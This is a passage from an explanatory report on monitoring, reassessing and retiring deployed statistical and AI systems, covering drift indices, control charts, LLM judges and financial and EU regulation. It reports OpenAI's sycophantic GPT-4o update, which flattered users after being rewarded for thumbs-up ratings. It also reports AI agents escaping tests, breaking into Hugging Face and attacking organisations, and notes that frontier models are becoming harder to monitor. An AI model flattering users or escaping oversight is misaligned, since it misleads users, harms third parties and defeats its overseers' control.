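By convention, an index below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 needs investigation, and one above 0.25 may require rebuilding the model. The example would therefore prompt an investigation, even though the applicants have moved towards higher scores.

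These limits have a weak basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis, who did not connect them to the number of applicants or to any particular size of shift. Even when the population has not changed, the index averages about (*B* − 1)/*n* by chance, where *B* is the number of bands and *n* the number of applicants. With ten bands and 50 applicants, that average is 0.18, which falls in the range for investigation. In the paper's simulations with these numbers and an unchanged population, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials.

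Another objection is that the upper limit of 0.25 misses real changes in large samples. With 500 applicants and a true index of 0.1, the measured index almost never reached 0.25. This objection is weaker, because a limit of 0.25 is not meant to trigger action at 0.1. Whether action is needed at 0.1 depends on how much damage a shift of that size does, which the index does not measure.

Ordinary significance tests can flag shifts too small to matter when the sample is large. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the share of men among 100,000 clients rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds this highly significant, but hardly any bank would want to rebuild a model because of it. Potgieter and colleagues instead suggest choosing the largest acceptable shift in any band, say five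 percentage points, and testing whether the data show a larger one. A manager can understand and challenge that limit much more easily than an index of 0.1.

The index can also move when the model's predictions barely change. du Pisanie and colleagues simulated 10,000 bank customers, then cut the share with no credit card from another provider from 50% to 30% and raised the share with one such card from 30% to 50%. The index for that input reached 0.20. The share of customers with no recent credit enquiries also rose, which lowered risk and nearly cancelled out the effect of the first change. The average predicted chance of default only fell from 9.92% to 9.69%, and an index for the final risk groups was only 0.02. The simulation changed the number of customers of each kind but kept each kind's behaviour the same, so the model had no new relationship to learn.

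In the same simulation, the index for outstanding balances was infinite, because a few customers fell into a band that had been empty when the model was built. A bank can merge such a band with its neighbour, but it should decide how before it sees the data.

A steady index can be just as misleading. If the economy worsens, the same mix of people may apply, but more of them may default. An index calculated from applications would stay near zero until the hardship showed up in the applicants' records.

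*The Population Accuracy Index* (Taplin and Hunt, 2019) proposed a replacement that is closer to what banks want to know. It compares how uncertain the model's average predictions are for current customers with how uncertain they were for the original ones. But it too is calculated from inputs, so it cannot detect that customers with the same records have started to behave differently, which only outcomes can show.

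### Control charts and cumulative sums

Once outcomes are available, the team has to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Factories have long done this with control charts. In the simplest kind, a *Shewhart chart*, staff plot each new figure and investigate any that falls outside set limits, often three standard deviations from the baseline.

Suppose that checkers find errors in 4% of a system's decisions in an average week, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. An upper limit set three standard deviations above the average is then 5.8%. If the true error rate jumped to 7%, the weekly figure would cross the limit almost at once. But if the true rate rose only to 4.6%, the weekly figure would cross it about once in 44 weeks, so the fault could go undetected for most of a year.

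A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, detects such small, lasting changes sooner because it adds them up. Each week the team takes the error rate, subtracts 4.3 (halfway between the normal 4% and the 4.6% it wants to detect) and adds the result to a running total, which can never fall below zero. Weekly rates of 4.9%, 4.2% and 5.0% would take the total to 0.6, then 0.5, then 1.2. A lasting rise to 4.6% adds an average of 0.3 points a week, so an alarm set at 3 points would go off after about ten weeks. At the normal rate, the total tends to fall back to zero.

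The team has to decide in advance what size of change matters. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, designed a chart to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would score badly on a standard health check. They used data from 2001 to 2004 as the baseline for monitoring births in 2005, and kept separate charts for first-time mothers and women who had given birth before.

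A lower alarm limit gives earlier warnings but more false ones. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) explains that the usual way to express this trade-off is the *average run length*, the average number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. *KAISEN* (2026) tested the trade-off on simulated shifts in clinical risk models for 16 diseases, with three runs for each.

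| Alarm limit, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Median delay, in time windows | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 0 | 11 of 48 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 1 | 5 of 48 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2 | 3 of 48 |

Doubling the limit avoided most of the false alarms, but three more shifts went undetected and detection was slightly delayed. That would be a good trade-off for a scheduling tool, but perhaps not for a system that decides who gets urgent treatment. Even at the lowest limit, seven shifts went undetected, so the absence of an alarm does not prove that nothing has changed.

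Seasonal patterns can cause false alarms too. Feng and colleagues suggest predicting each figure for the time of year and charting only the difference between the actual and predicted values.

### False alarms and sample sizes

Large monitoring dashboards produce false alarms even when every measure on them is reliable. If a team tracks 40 independent measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a month, the chance of at least one false alarm that month is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. The team should expect about five false alarms a year. In practice, measures often move together, which makes a month with a false alarm less likely but means that several alarms may go off at once.

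The team could cut each measure's false-alarm rate to 0.025%, which would lower the monthly chance of any false alarm to about 1%, but the team would then miss more real faults. It would be better to use a few measures to trigger an urgent response and the rest to find out what went wrong.

Checking one measure repeatedly makes false alarms more likely, because each check is another chance to be wrong. Teams commonly recalculate a statistical test at the 5% level whenever a new result arrives. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports that this raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Methods designed for continuous checking keep the total chance of a false alarm below a set level, however often the team checks.

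Having too few outcomes is often a bigger obstacle than having too many alarms. The number of known outcomes needed to detect a rise in an error rate from *p*₀ to *p*₁ is about

*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

for a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the rise. For a rise from 4% to 5%, this comes to about 3,200. A department that learns 400 outcomes a month would need eight months, during which the system would make a quarter more errors than expected. A rise from 4% to 8% takes only about 235 outcomes, or less than three weeks.

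The formula treats the 4% baseline as exact. If the department also has to estimate the baseline from a sample, it needs about 6,700 outcomes from each period.

Changes are much harder to detect in small groups. If 5% of the 400 monthly outcomes belong to one ethnic group, detecting the same one-point rise in that group would take more than 13 years. Unless the department can collect more cases from that group, it will notice only large changes.

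Monitoring a group only as part of an overall average can miss a fault that affects that group. Li simulated a mild loss of quality in a single topic. A single overall measure never detected it, even when an expensive, more reliable model graded 30% of the outputs. Separate measures for each topic did detect it at the same cost. Teams therefore need a separate measure for any group that a fault could harm without moving the average, and they need to set false-alarm rates that account for the extra measures.

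### Outcomes that arrive late or that the system changes

A bank may have to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults, and it never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Hospitals have similar delays. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model built to predict 30-day survival also be tested on how well it predicts five-day survival. The early measure can be imperfect, since a false alarm only leads to an investigation. For loans, missed payments in the first three months could serve as the early measure.

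The team should still check the early measure against the final outcomes as they arrive. If a bank gives new customers a three-month payment holiday, early missed payments will almost disappear, but the number of eventual defaults may not change.

A system can also alter the outcome it predicts. For example, a model warns that 100 patients are about to have dangerously low blood pressure, and 60 of them would have it without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 40 of those episodes. In the records, only 20 of the 100 warnings came true, so a useful model appears to be wrong 80% of the time. Feng and colleagues note that the more effective a model is, the faster its performance will seem to decline. Retraining the model on these records could lead it to predict a low risk for such patients.

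The bias can also run the other way, as with the sepsis alerts that could help to create the cases they predicted.

The cleanest solution is to withhold the predictions for a random sample of cases and observe the outcomes. This is easy to justify for a tool that predicts missed appointments, but very hard for one that warns of a medical emergency. Analysts can instead try to estimate statistically what would have happened without the alert, but the methods rely on strong assumptions that must hold throughout monitoring. Feng and colleagues say there is no definitive solution. At a minimum, staff can record whether they acted on each alert, so that analysts do not count every prevented emergency as a false alarm.

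### Systems with no single right answer

Generated text often cannot be checked against a single correct answer, as a prediction of loan default can, because two quite different summaries of the same complaint can both be good. Organisations therefore usually have people grade a sample of outputs against written criteria. Many also use a second language model as a judge, since people cannot read every output.

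*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is Netflix's unusually detailed account of monitoring after deployment. The company tested short messages that explain why it recommends a film or series, and its system produced hundreds of thousands of them a week. Three model judges each applied one pass-or-fail criterion. The system rewrote a rejected message up to three times and dropped it if it still failed. More than 75% of messages eventually passed.

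That pass rate would also rise if a judge became too lenient, so Netflix checked the judges by having people grade about 300 messages each week and comparing the verdicts. If agreement fell too far, software proposed new wording for the judges' criteria, and a person reviewed the change before it took effect. Netflix also compared the judges' reasons with the human graders', since a judge can reject a bad message for the wrong reason and so give misleading instructions for the rewrite.

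Three hundred messages a week is a modest sample for finding rare failures. If 5% of the messages are bad, people will see about 15 bad ones a week. If the judge catches 12 of them, its measured success rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Five weeks of grading would reduce the margin to about 9 points. The company can detect within a week that the judge has stopped working, but a gradual decline will take longer to detect.

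A language model used to score a product's outputs can become an unreliable judge if the model itself changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that companies that host language models rarely disclose version numbers or detailed changes. Customers who see scores fall may therefore not know whether their product got worse or the judge became stricter.

Li separates these explanations by having the current judge regularly regrade a fixed set of outputs that people have already graded. Because the outputs and human grades stay the same, a growing gap between the judge's grades and the human ones must come from the judge. When Li replaced one version of Google's Gemini with another, the method identified a changed judge in all 60 trials. The effect of a stricter judge prompt was harder to identify because it also made the product look worse, but the method still correctly attributed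 the change to the judge in 110 of 120 trials. With summaries instead of general answers, it was correct in all 240 trials.

A judge can also lose agreement with people when it stays the same but the work changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this "judge drift" and notes that new kinds of users, cases or company policies can cause it. Li's fixed set would not reveal this, because it contains only old cases. An organisation needs both a fixed set and a fresh sample that people grade, as at Netflix.

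The fresh sample should include unflagged outputs, as an audit of screening decisions should. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a mix of ordinary, flagged and borderline cases, because the judge and another automated check may have made the same mistake.

Even with a reliable judge, the team has to find the cause of a fall in quality. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists possible causes besides the users' prompts, including the model, the documents it retrieves, the tools it uses and its rules for refusing requests. Saving the version and settings of each part with every output would narrow the search.

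### What hospitals check

Many organisations do much less than this. In a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025, about 65% used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias, MedTech Dive reports. Hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to evaluate their models.

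These figures probably overstate how well hospitals monitor their models. A hospital that tested one model once, before launch, could count as having evaluated its models, and the survey relied on hospitals' own reports.

The US government's health-technology office, ASTP (2025), found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. It also found that most of these hospitals evaluated or monitored models after deployment, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. The unmonitored models may be harmless scheduling tools, or they may be models that nobody has time to check. A hospital can find out which by comparing its list of monitored models with the risk tiers in its inventory.

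Three-quarters of hospitals also said that more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Doctors, statisticians and IT staff can all contribute, but if an alarm goes to three committees, the response may be delayed until each has met. The monitoring plan should name one person who must respond, and a deputy for when that person is away.

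## Deciding when to reassess, suspend or retire a system

The person who responds to an alarm has to decide how much of the original assessment to repeat. A *quick check* takes a few hours and confirms that the system, its use and its test results still match the approval. A *partial reassessment* repeats the steps that a change could have affected. A *full reassessment* repeats screening and every later stage.

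Alarms are only one reason to look again. The table suggests how to respond to common triggers for a system in a high tier.

| Trigger | Start with | Do more if |
|---|---|---|
| A scheduled date | Partial reassessment of whatever has changed | Many changes have built up: full |
| A breached monitoring limit | Partial reassessment of the failing measure | Nobody can find the cause: full |
| An incident | Partial reassessment of the failure | The original assessment should have found the fault: full |
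| A change to the model or its data | Partial reassessment of accuracy, subgroups and safeguards | The developer has switched to a different kind of model: full |
| A new use | Full reassessment | |
| A new user group | Partial reassessment, with tests on that group | The group is more vulnerable to harm: full |
| A supplier's update | Quick check on a fixed set of test cases | The results change: partial |
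| A change in law | Quick check of whether the new rule applies | It adds requirements: partial. It raises the tier: full |

Developers of frontier models also reassess a model when its capabilities increase. For a low-tier system, a quick check is enough for most triggers, but a new use, such as asking a bank's email assistant to judge loan applications, should always send it back to screening.

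Supplier updates are the easiest trigger to miss because suppliers may not announce them. The bank can rerun 200 past applications through its lending system every week and compare the decisions with the previous week's. If 12 decisions change, staff can examine them before deciding whether to take further action.

### When small changes add up

Suppose the bank updates its lending system six times in a year, and each update raises the error rate by 0.3 percentage points. The bank accepts any update that is no more than 0.5 points worse than the version before it. All six updates pass, but the error rate rises from 4% to 5.8%.

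The bank could prevent this by comparing each update with the version reviewers last assessed in full. The second update would then exceed the half-point allowance. Under the sample-size formula used for monitoring, the bank would also need only about 1,000 known outcomes to detect the whole rise to 5.8%, compared with about 34,000 for the first step to 4.3%.

Several changes that are harmless on their own can also interact to produce a bad result. Testers therefore need to examine the combined system, using tests that would reveal the fault.

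### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial by itself. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users would mark with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

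OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results of its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no test in the launch process measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company launched it anyway because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. Those results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and the update had trained the model to earn them. A more flattering model could therefore do better in both training and the trial.

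OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The company then changed its launch process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can block a launch even if the evidence is only qualitative.
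- Sycophancy tests are part of the checks before deployment.
- Some updates will first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change matters most, because the testers had noticed something the measurements missed. But OpenAI still decides how much weight to give their doubts. A firmer rule would delay a launch whenever expert testers object, until someone has written and run a test for their concern.

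### Approving changes in advance

Medical device manufacturers in the United States must generally apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This could discourage them from improving AI models that need frequent retraining. The FDA therefore lets them submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

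The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the results the model must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control those risks.

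One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan for this software lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided the model remains almost as good at detecting instability. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original device detects 90% of episodes and the plan allows that rate to fall by at most three percentage points.

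The manufacturer retrains the model as planned and significantly reduces false alarms. The new version detects 895 of 1,000 test episodes, or 89.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.9 points. The lower end of that range, 87.6%, is above the 87% minimum. The manufacturer can release the update after it revises the labelling, informs users and documents the change. If the test had included only 200 episodes and the model had detected 179, the rate would also be 89.5%, but the update would fail because the lower end would be about 85%.

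After another round of retraining, the manufacturer finds that the model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this ability. The plan contains no method for testing such predictions, so the manufacturer must submit a new application, even though it retrained the model as the plan required.

A planned change can also require a new application if the manufacturer departs from the agreed method. In another FDA example, a manufacturer needs a new application because it retrained ventilator software as planned but judged the results against a different reference standard.

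The alarm example also prevents small losses from adding up, because the manufacturer must compare every update with the *original* device.

These plans work best when a manufacturer can state in advance what will change and how to measure the result. They would be harder to write for a general-purpose chatbot. A plan based on OpenAI's tests at the time would probably have permitted the sycophantic update.

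### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone *substantially modifies* a high-risk system. A change is substantial if it happens after the system goes on the market, the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and technical documents do not count as substantial.

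The provider of a CV-ranking tool could therefore plan to retrain it every quarter within stated limits on accuracy and bias. If the provider later sold the tool for choosing which employees to dismiss, the tool would need a new assessment because its intended purpose would have changed.

The EU's approach resembles the FDA's, but the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it. In the EU, the provider of a CV-ranking tool assesses its own system, so it could write a plan vague enough to cover almost any retraining. Guidelines could limit this, but the Commission's AI Office was still developing them in mid-2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

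According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a customer also takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or repurposes another system in a way that makes it high-risk. A bank that turned a bought email assistant into a lending system would become its provider.

The exemption for older systems depends on a separate test of whether their design has changed significantly. The European Union clarified in July 2026 that if a provider sells one unit of a system before the high-risk rules start, it can keep selling identical units to new customers without meeting those rules. This gives the provider a reason to postpone improvements or divide them into small steps.

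Deployers that must complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment will also have to update it when relevant elements change during use, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This duty begins on 2 December 2027.

### Monitoring and incident reports under EU law

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which means checking throughout a system's lifetime that it still complies, and to write a plan for doing so. The Act originally required the Commission to impose a standard template for these plans. Under the July 2026 amendments, the Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

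Providers must also report serious incidents to the national authorities. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) puts the deadlines at 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of incident.

| Serious incident | Latest time to report, once the provider knows of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

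These are outer limits, since a provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

The deadline starts when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that never looks for problems might never have to report one. This is most likely with discrimination. A death is hard to overlook, but a bank may not notice that its lending system wrongly refuses more women than men unless it compares the error rates. The monitoring duty is meant to make providers aware of such problems, but it will do so only if they measure the right things.

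In practice, providers should expect the incident-reporting and monitoring duties to begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting, and the amendments did not postpone that article or the one on monitoring. But they postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and kept the exemption for older systems.

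### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce risks, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It first used its powers that month, when it asked leading developers about security, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

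In October the EU sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

According to Uuk's November summary, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An organisation could ask itself similar questions after any serious incident.

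By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. It was also preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg's sources cited by Stanciuc. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

It is uncertain whether the law covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it applies to models that escape a test. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The practical case for that reading is good, because the attacked organisations had not agreed to take part in any research, but the legal case is weaker.

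The Commission also depends heavily on what the companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, several civil-society groups urge the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims itself.

### Suspending a system

A monitoring plan may specify when to stop a system, but someone needs the authority to stop it. In the bank's plan, the duty manager should be able to suspend automatic refusals without first asking the head of lending, who has loan targets to meet. Restarting them should be harder, requiring agreement from both the person who accepted the residual risk and a reviewer who has seen evidence that the fault is gone.

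Staff will suspend a system more readily if they can stop only the harmful part. The bank could send all refusals to loan officers and let the system keep approving loans, unless the fault also affects approvals.

The organisation also needs a tested fallback. If the bank gets 1,000 applications a month and an officer needs 45 minutes for each, handling them all manually takes 750 hours a month, which requires about five full-time officers. If the bank has kept only two, they can process 400 applications and the backlog grows by 600 a month. Managers would then be under pressure to restart the system before anyone had repaired it. The bank could switch the system off for one day each quarter to find out whether its staff can cope.

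For software, the previous version is often the best fallback. OpenAI could withdraw its update within about a day because it still had an earlier version of GPT-4o to restore. But an old version may have its own faults, so the organisation should check that it still works with current data and has no known security flaws.

### Correcting past decisions and retiring systems

An organisation that stops a system should also help the people the system has already harmed. Suppose the bank's alarm goes off on 15 May and engineers trace the fault to an update on 1 March. The bank should review every refusal since 1 March, contact the applicants it wrongly refused, and reconsider their applications. If nobody can date the fault, the review should go back to the last test the system passed. The bank should also remove the faulty decisions from any data it uses to train the next version.

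The FDA suggests that manufacturers updating a device consider rerunning past patients' data on the new model and telling patients and users about any clinically meaningful differences. This is harder with a chatbot, because the company may not know who acted on the chatbot's advice. Neither of OpenAI's two statements about GPT-4o mentions an attempt to find users the update had harmed.

An organisation should retire a system if it cannot repair it at a reasonable cost, if a safer replacement is available, or if nobody will take responsibility for it. Before switching it off, staff need to find out which other systems use its output. A fraud detector that relies on a retired lending system's scores might otherwise keep using the last ones it received. Staff should also revoke the system's access to data and mark it as retired in the inventory, without deleting the entry.

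The organisation should keep the assessments, the approval, the incident reports, and enough information about each version to explain past decisions. An applicant may challenge a refusal after the system is retired. Privacy law may require the organisation to delete some personal data, so it should decide before retirement what to keep and for how long.

### Annual reviews and reviews after events

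An annual review is easy to plan and does not depend on anyone noticing a problem, but it can be slow to catch faults. If faults begin at random times and the review finds all of them, they last six months on average before it does. Reviewing high-tier systems in depth every year is also expensive and takes reviewers away from new systems.

Reviews triggered by events find faults faster than scheduled reviews, but only faults that set off a trigger. Suppose that triggers reveal 80% of faults after two weeks and never reveal the rest. Adding an annual review would reduce the average delay in finding a fault to about seven weeks, and adding quarterly reviews instead would reduce it to about three.

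Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that government agencies review their arrangements for governing AI every three or six months and always examine incidents, near misses, model updates and increases in a system's autonomy. Some events would automatically lead to tighter controls or suspension. Xavier has not tested the proposal, and how often to review remains a matter of judgement.

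Combining scheduled reviews with triggers makes sense if the reviews look for what the triggers could have missed. For a high-tier system, reviewers might interview users about new uses, add up the small changes since the last full assessment, and check that the alarms still work. For an email assistant, it may be enough to ask once a year what staff use it for and whether the supplier has changed it.

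## Validating credit, trading and payment systems

US banks now have more freedom to decide how often to review their models. The 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for reviewing each model at least once a year. Its replacement, SR 26-2, lets the timing depend on the model. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued it on 17 April 2026, mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

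### The US guidance of April 2026

Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks judge a model by its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose, and by its inherent risk. Models that help meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally count as riskier.

A bank may only need to list and watch an immaterial model, so it has an incentive to keep its models small. Suppose a bank fully validates any model that affects more than $50 million of lending a year. It could avoid fully validating a model that affects $216 million by splitting it into five regional versions of about $43 million each. The agencies' remedy is to assess aggregate risk as well, by looking for models that share data, assumptions or methods and could therefore fail together.

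Validation has three parts. Reviewers check *conceptual soundness* by examining the model's design, assumptions, data and development tests. In *outcomes analysis*, they compare the model's outputs with actual outcomes. They use *ongoing monitoring*, with measures such as the population stability index, to check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.

Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, sound practice is to tell users about the model's limitations and add controls, such as a cap on its use or closer monitoring. The same principles apply to models a bank buys, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

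The new guidance has a narrower scope than the old guidance. A model now has to be a "complex" quantitative method, and the agencies exclude simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. They also exclude generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that these are new and changing rapidly. Banks must use their own risk management to decide how to control these systems. The guidance still covers ordinary machine learning, such as a model that predicts loan defaults.

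None of this is enforceable, and examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

In November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's examiners that addresses the systems the April guidance had left out. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that US law previously called artificial intelligence, together with the technology's promise and potential, so the term covers a customer-service chatbot. The term is misleading, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. The OCC prepared the framework with AI assistance, and a person reviewed and approved it.

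The OCC suggests that banks could tighten controls as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. Banks may classify a use by those consequences, by how much agency they give the system, and by how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

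The framework includes an illustrative method for assigning risk tiers. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors a bank could consider when classifying a use, including whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers, what the system is permitted to do, and which other systems depend on it. A bank may classify each use before deployment and again after a material change.

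The framework distinguishes between two kinds of human oversight. A *human in the loop* approves an output or action before it takes effect, while a *human on the loop* watches the system and can intervene. The choice greatly affects staffing. Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 2,000 card refunds a day. If an employee needs two minutes to check each one, approving them all takes about 67 hours of work a day, or nine full-time employees. One employee could watch all 2,000 on a screen but would probably miss most individual errors. The bank could require approval for refunds above $200 and automatically limit the daily total of the rest.

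Average error rates are not enough to validate a payment system. An agent that handles 2,000 refunds a day and wrongly pays $20 on one in a hundred costs the bank $400 a day. If it misreads a currency once and wrongly pays $2 million, that single error costs as much as 5,000 days of the small ones. Morrison Foerster notes that monitoring may cover rare events like this as well as average performance.

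Examiners should adjust their reviews to the materiality of each use and not treat AI as a separate category of risk. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. Many probably will anyway, since it shows what an examiner may ask.

### Singapore and the United Kingdom

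The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued a single set of guidelines for all AI on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and, according to Digital Policy Alert, cover generative AI and agents. The draft had three dimensions for rating a use of AI: its *impact* on the institution and its customers, the *complexity* of the technology, and the institution's *reliance* on it, which grows as the system becomes more autonomous. This resembles the American approach, except that reliance is a separate measure.

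Institutions can introduce the guidelines in two phases, according to Tan's (2026) *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. They should meet the expectations on oversight and risk-management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on staff capabilities and controls over each system's life cycle by 7 October 2028. The draft had offered a single 12-month transition, according to Fintech News Singapore's *Proposed rules show MAS is ready to end unchecked AI growth*. The draft's life-cycle controls included drift detection, the ability to deactivate a system, and revalidation after significant changes.

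The order makes sense, because an institution has to know which systems it has before it can decide how to control them. But a bank could have an agent in a high tier for a year before the controls on it are fully in place. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. These banks place models in tiers by materiality and complexity, and for AI they can count poor explainability towards complexity. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole framework. The regulator also wants banks to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that do not count as models; the US agencies excluded such methods in April.

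| | US, April 2026 | OCC, November 2026 | Singapore | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Banks, mainly above $30 billion in assets | OCC examiners | All financial institutions | Banks with approved internal capital models |
| Generative and agentic AI | Excluded | Main subject | Included | No general exclusion |
| What determines the controls | Materiality and inherent risk | Consequences, transfer of agency, human oversight | Impact, complexity, reliance | Materiality and complexity |
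| Status | In use, not enforceable | In use, sets no expectations for banks | Phased in from October 2027 | In force since May 2024 |

### A credit model from screening to retirement

Suppose a bank builds a machine-learning model to decide on car loans. The model is neither generative nor agentic, so the April guidance covers it. The bank receives 24,000 applications a year and approves 60% of them, or 14,400, lending an average of $15,000 on each. These figures are invented.

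| Stage | What the bank finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | The model will control $216 million of lending a year | Sends it to full validation, as it does for any model above $50 million |
| Tier | The model has 45 inputs and three years of training data with no recession | Puts it in the top tier, since both materiality and inherent risk are high |
| Conceptual soundness | Staff record 3 of the 45 inputs only after approving a loan | Removes them and retrains the model |
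| Outcomes analysis | The model predicts 300 defaults among 10,000 newer loans, but 360 occur | Raises the predicted default rates by a fifth |
| Use before full validation | The old model's supplier ends support three months early | Allows 600 loans of at most $10,000, which limits the possible loss to $6 million |
| Approval | Defaults will cost an expected $3.9 million a year | Has the head of consumer lending accept that loss in writing |
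| Monitoring | 34 of one month's 1,200 new borrowers miss an early payment, above the limit of 31 | Investigates within five working days |
| Reassessment | 17 of the 34 applied through a new dealer website | Sends that website's applications to loan officers |
| Retirement | Customers are still repaying 40,000 of the model's loans | Keeps its records and continues to monitor the loans |

The three inputs removed at the conceptual stage show a common fault, which is using information that isn't available when someone applies. One might be the number of calls from the collections department, which predicts default extremely well but is always zero at application. A test on old loans would make the model look excellent, because the test data would also include calls made after the application.

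In the outcomes analysis, the gap between 300 predicted defaults and 360 actual ones is too large to attribute to chance. If the model's predictions were right, the number of defaults would have a standard deviation of about 17, so a gap of 60 would be very unlikely. In a test on 500 loans, the same percentage gap would be 15 predicted defaults and 18 actual ones, and the reviewers could conclude almost nothing from it.

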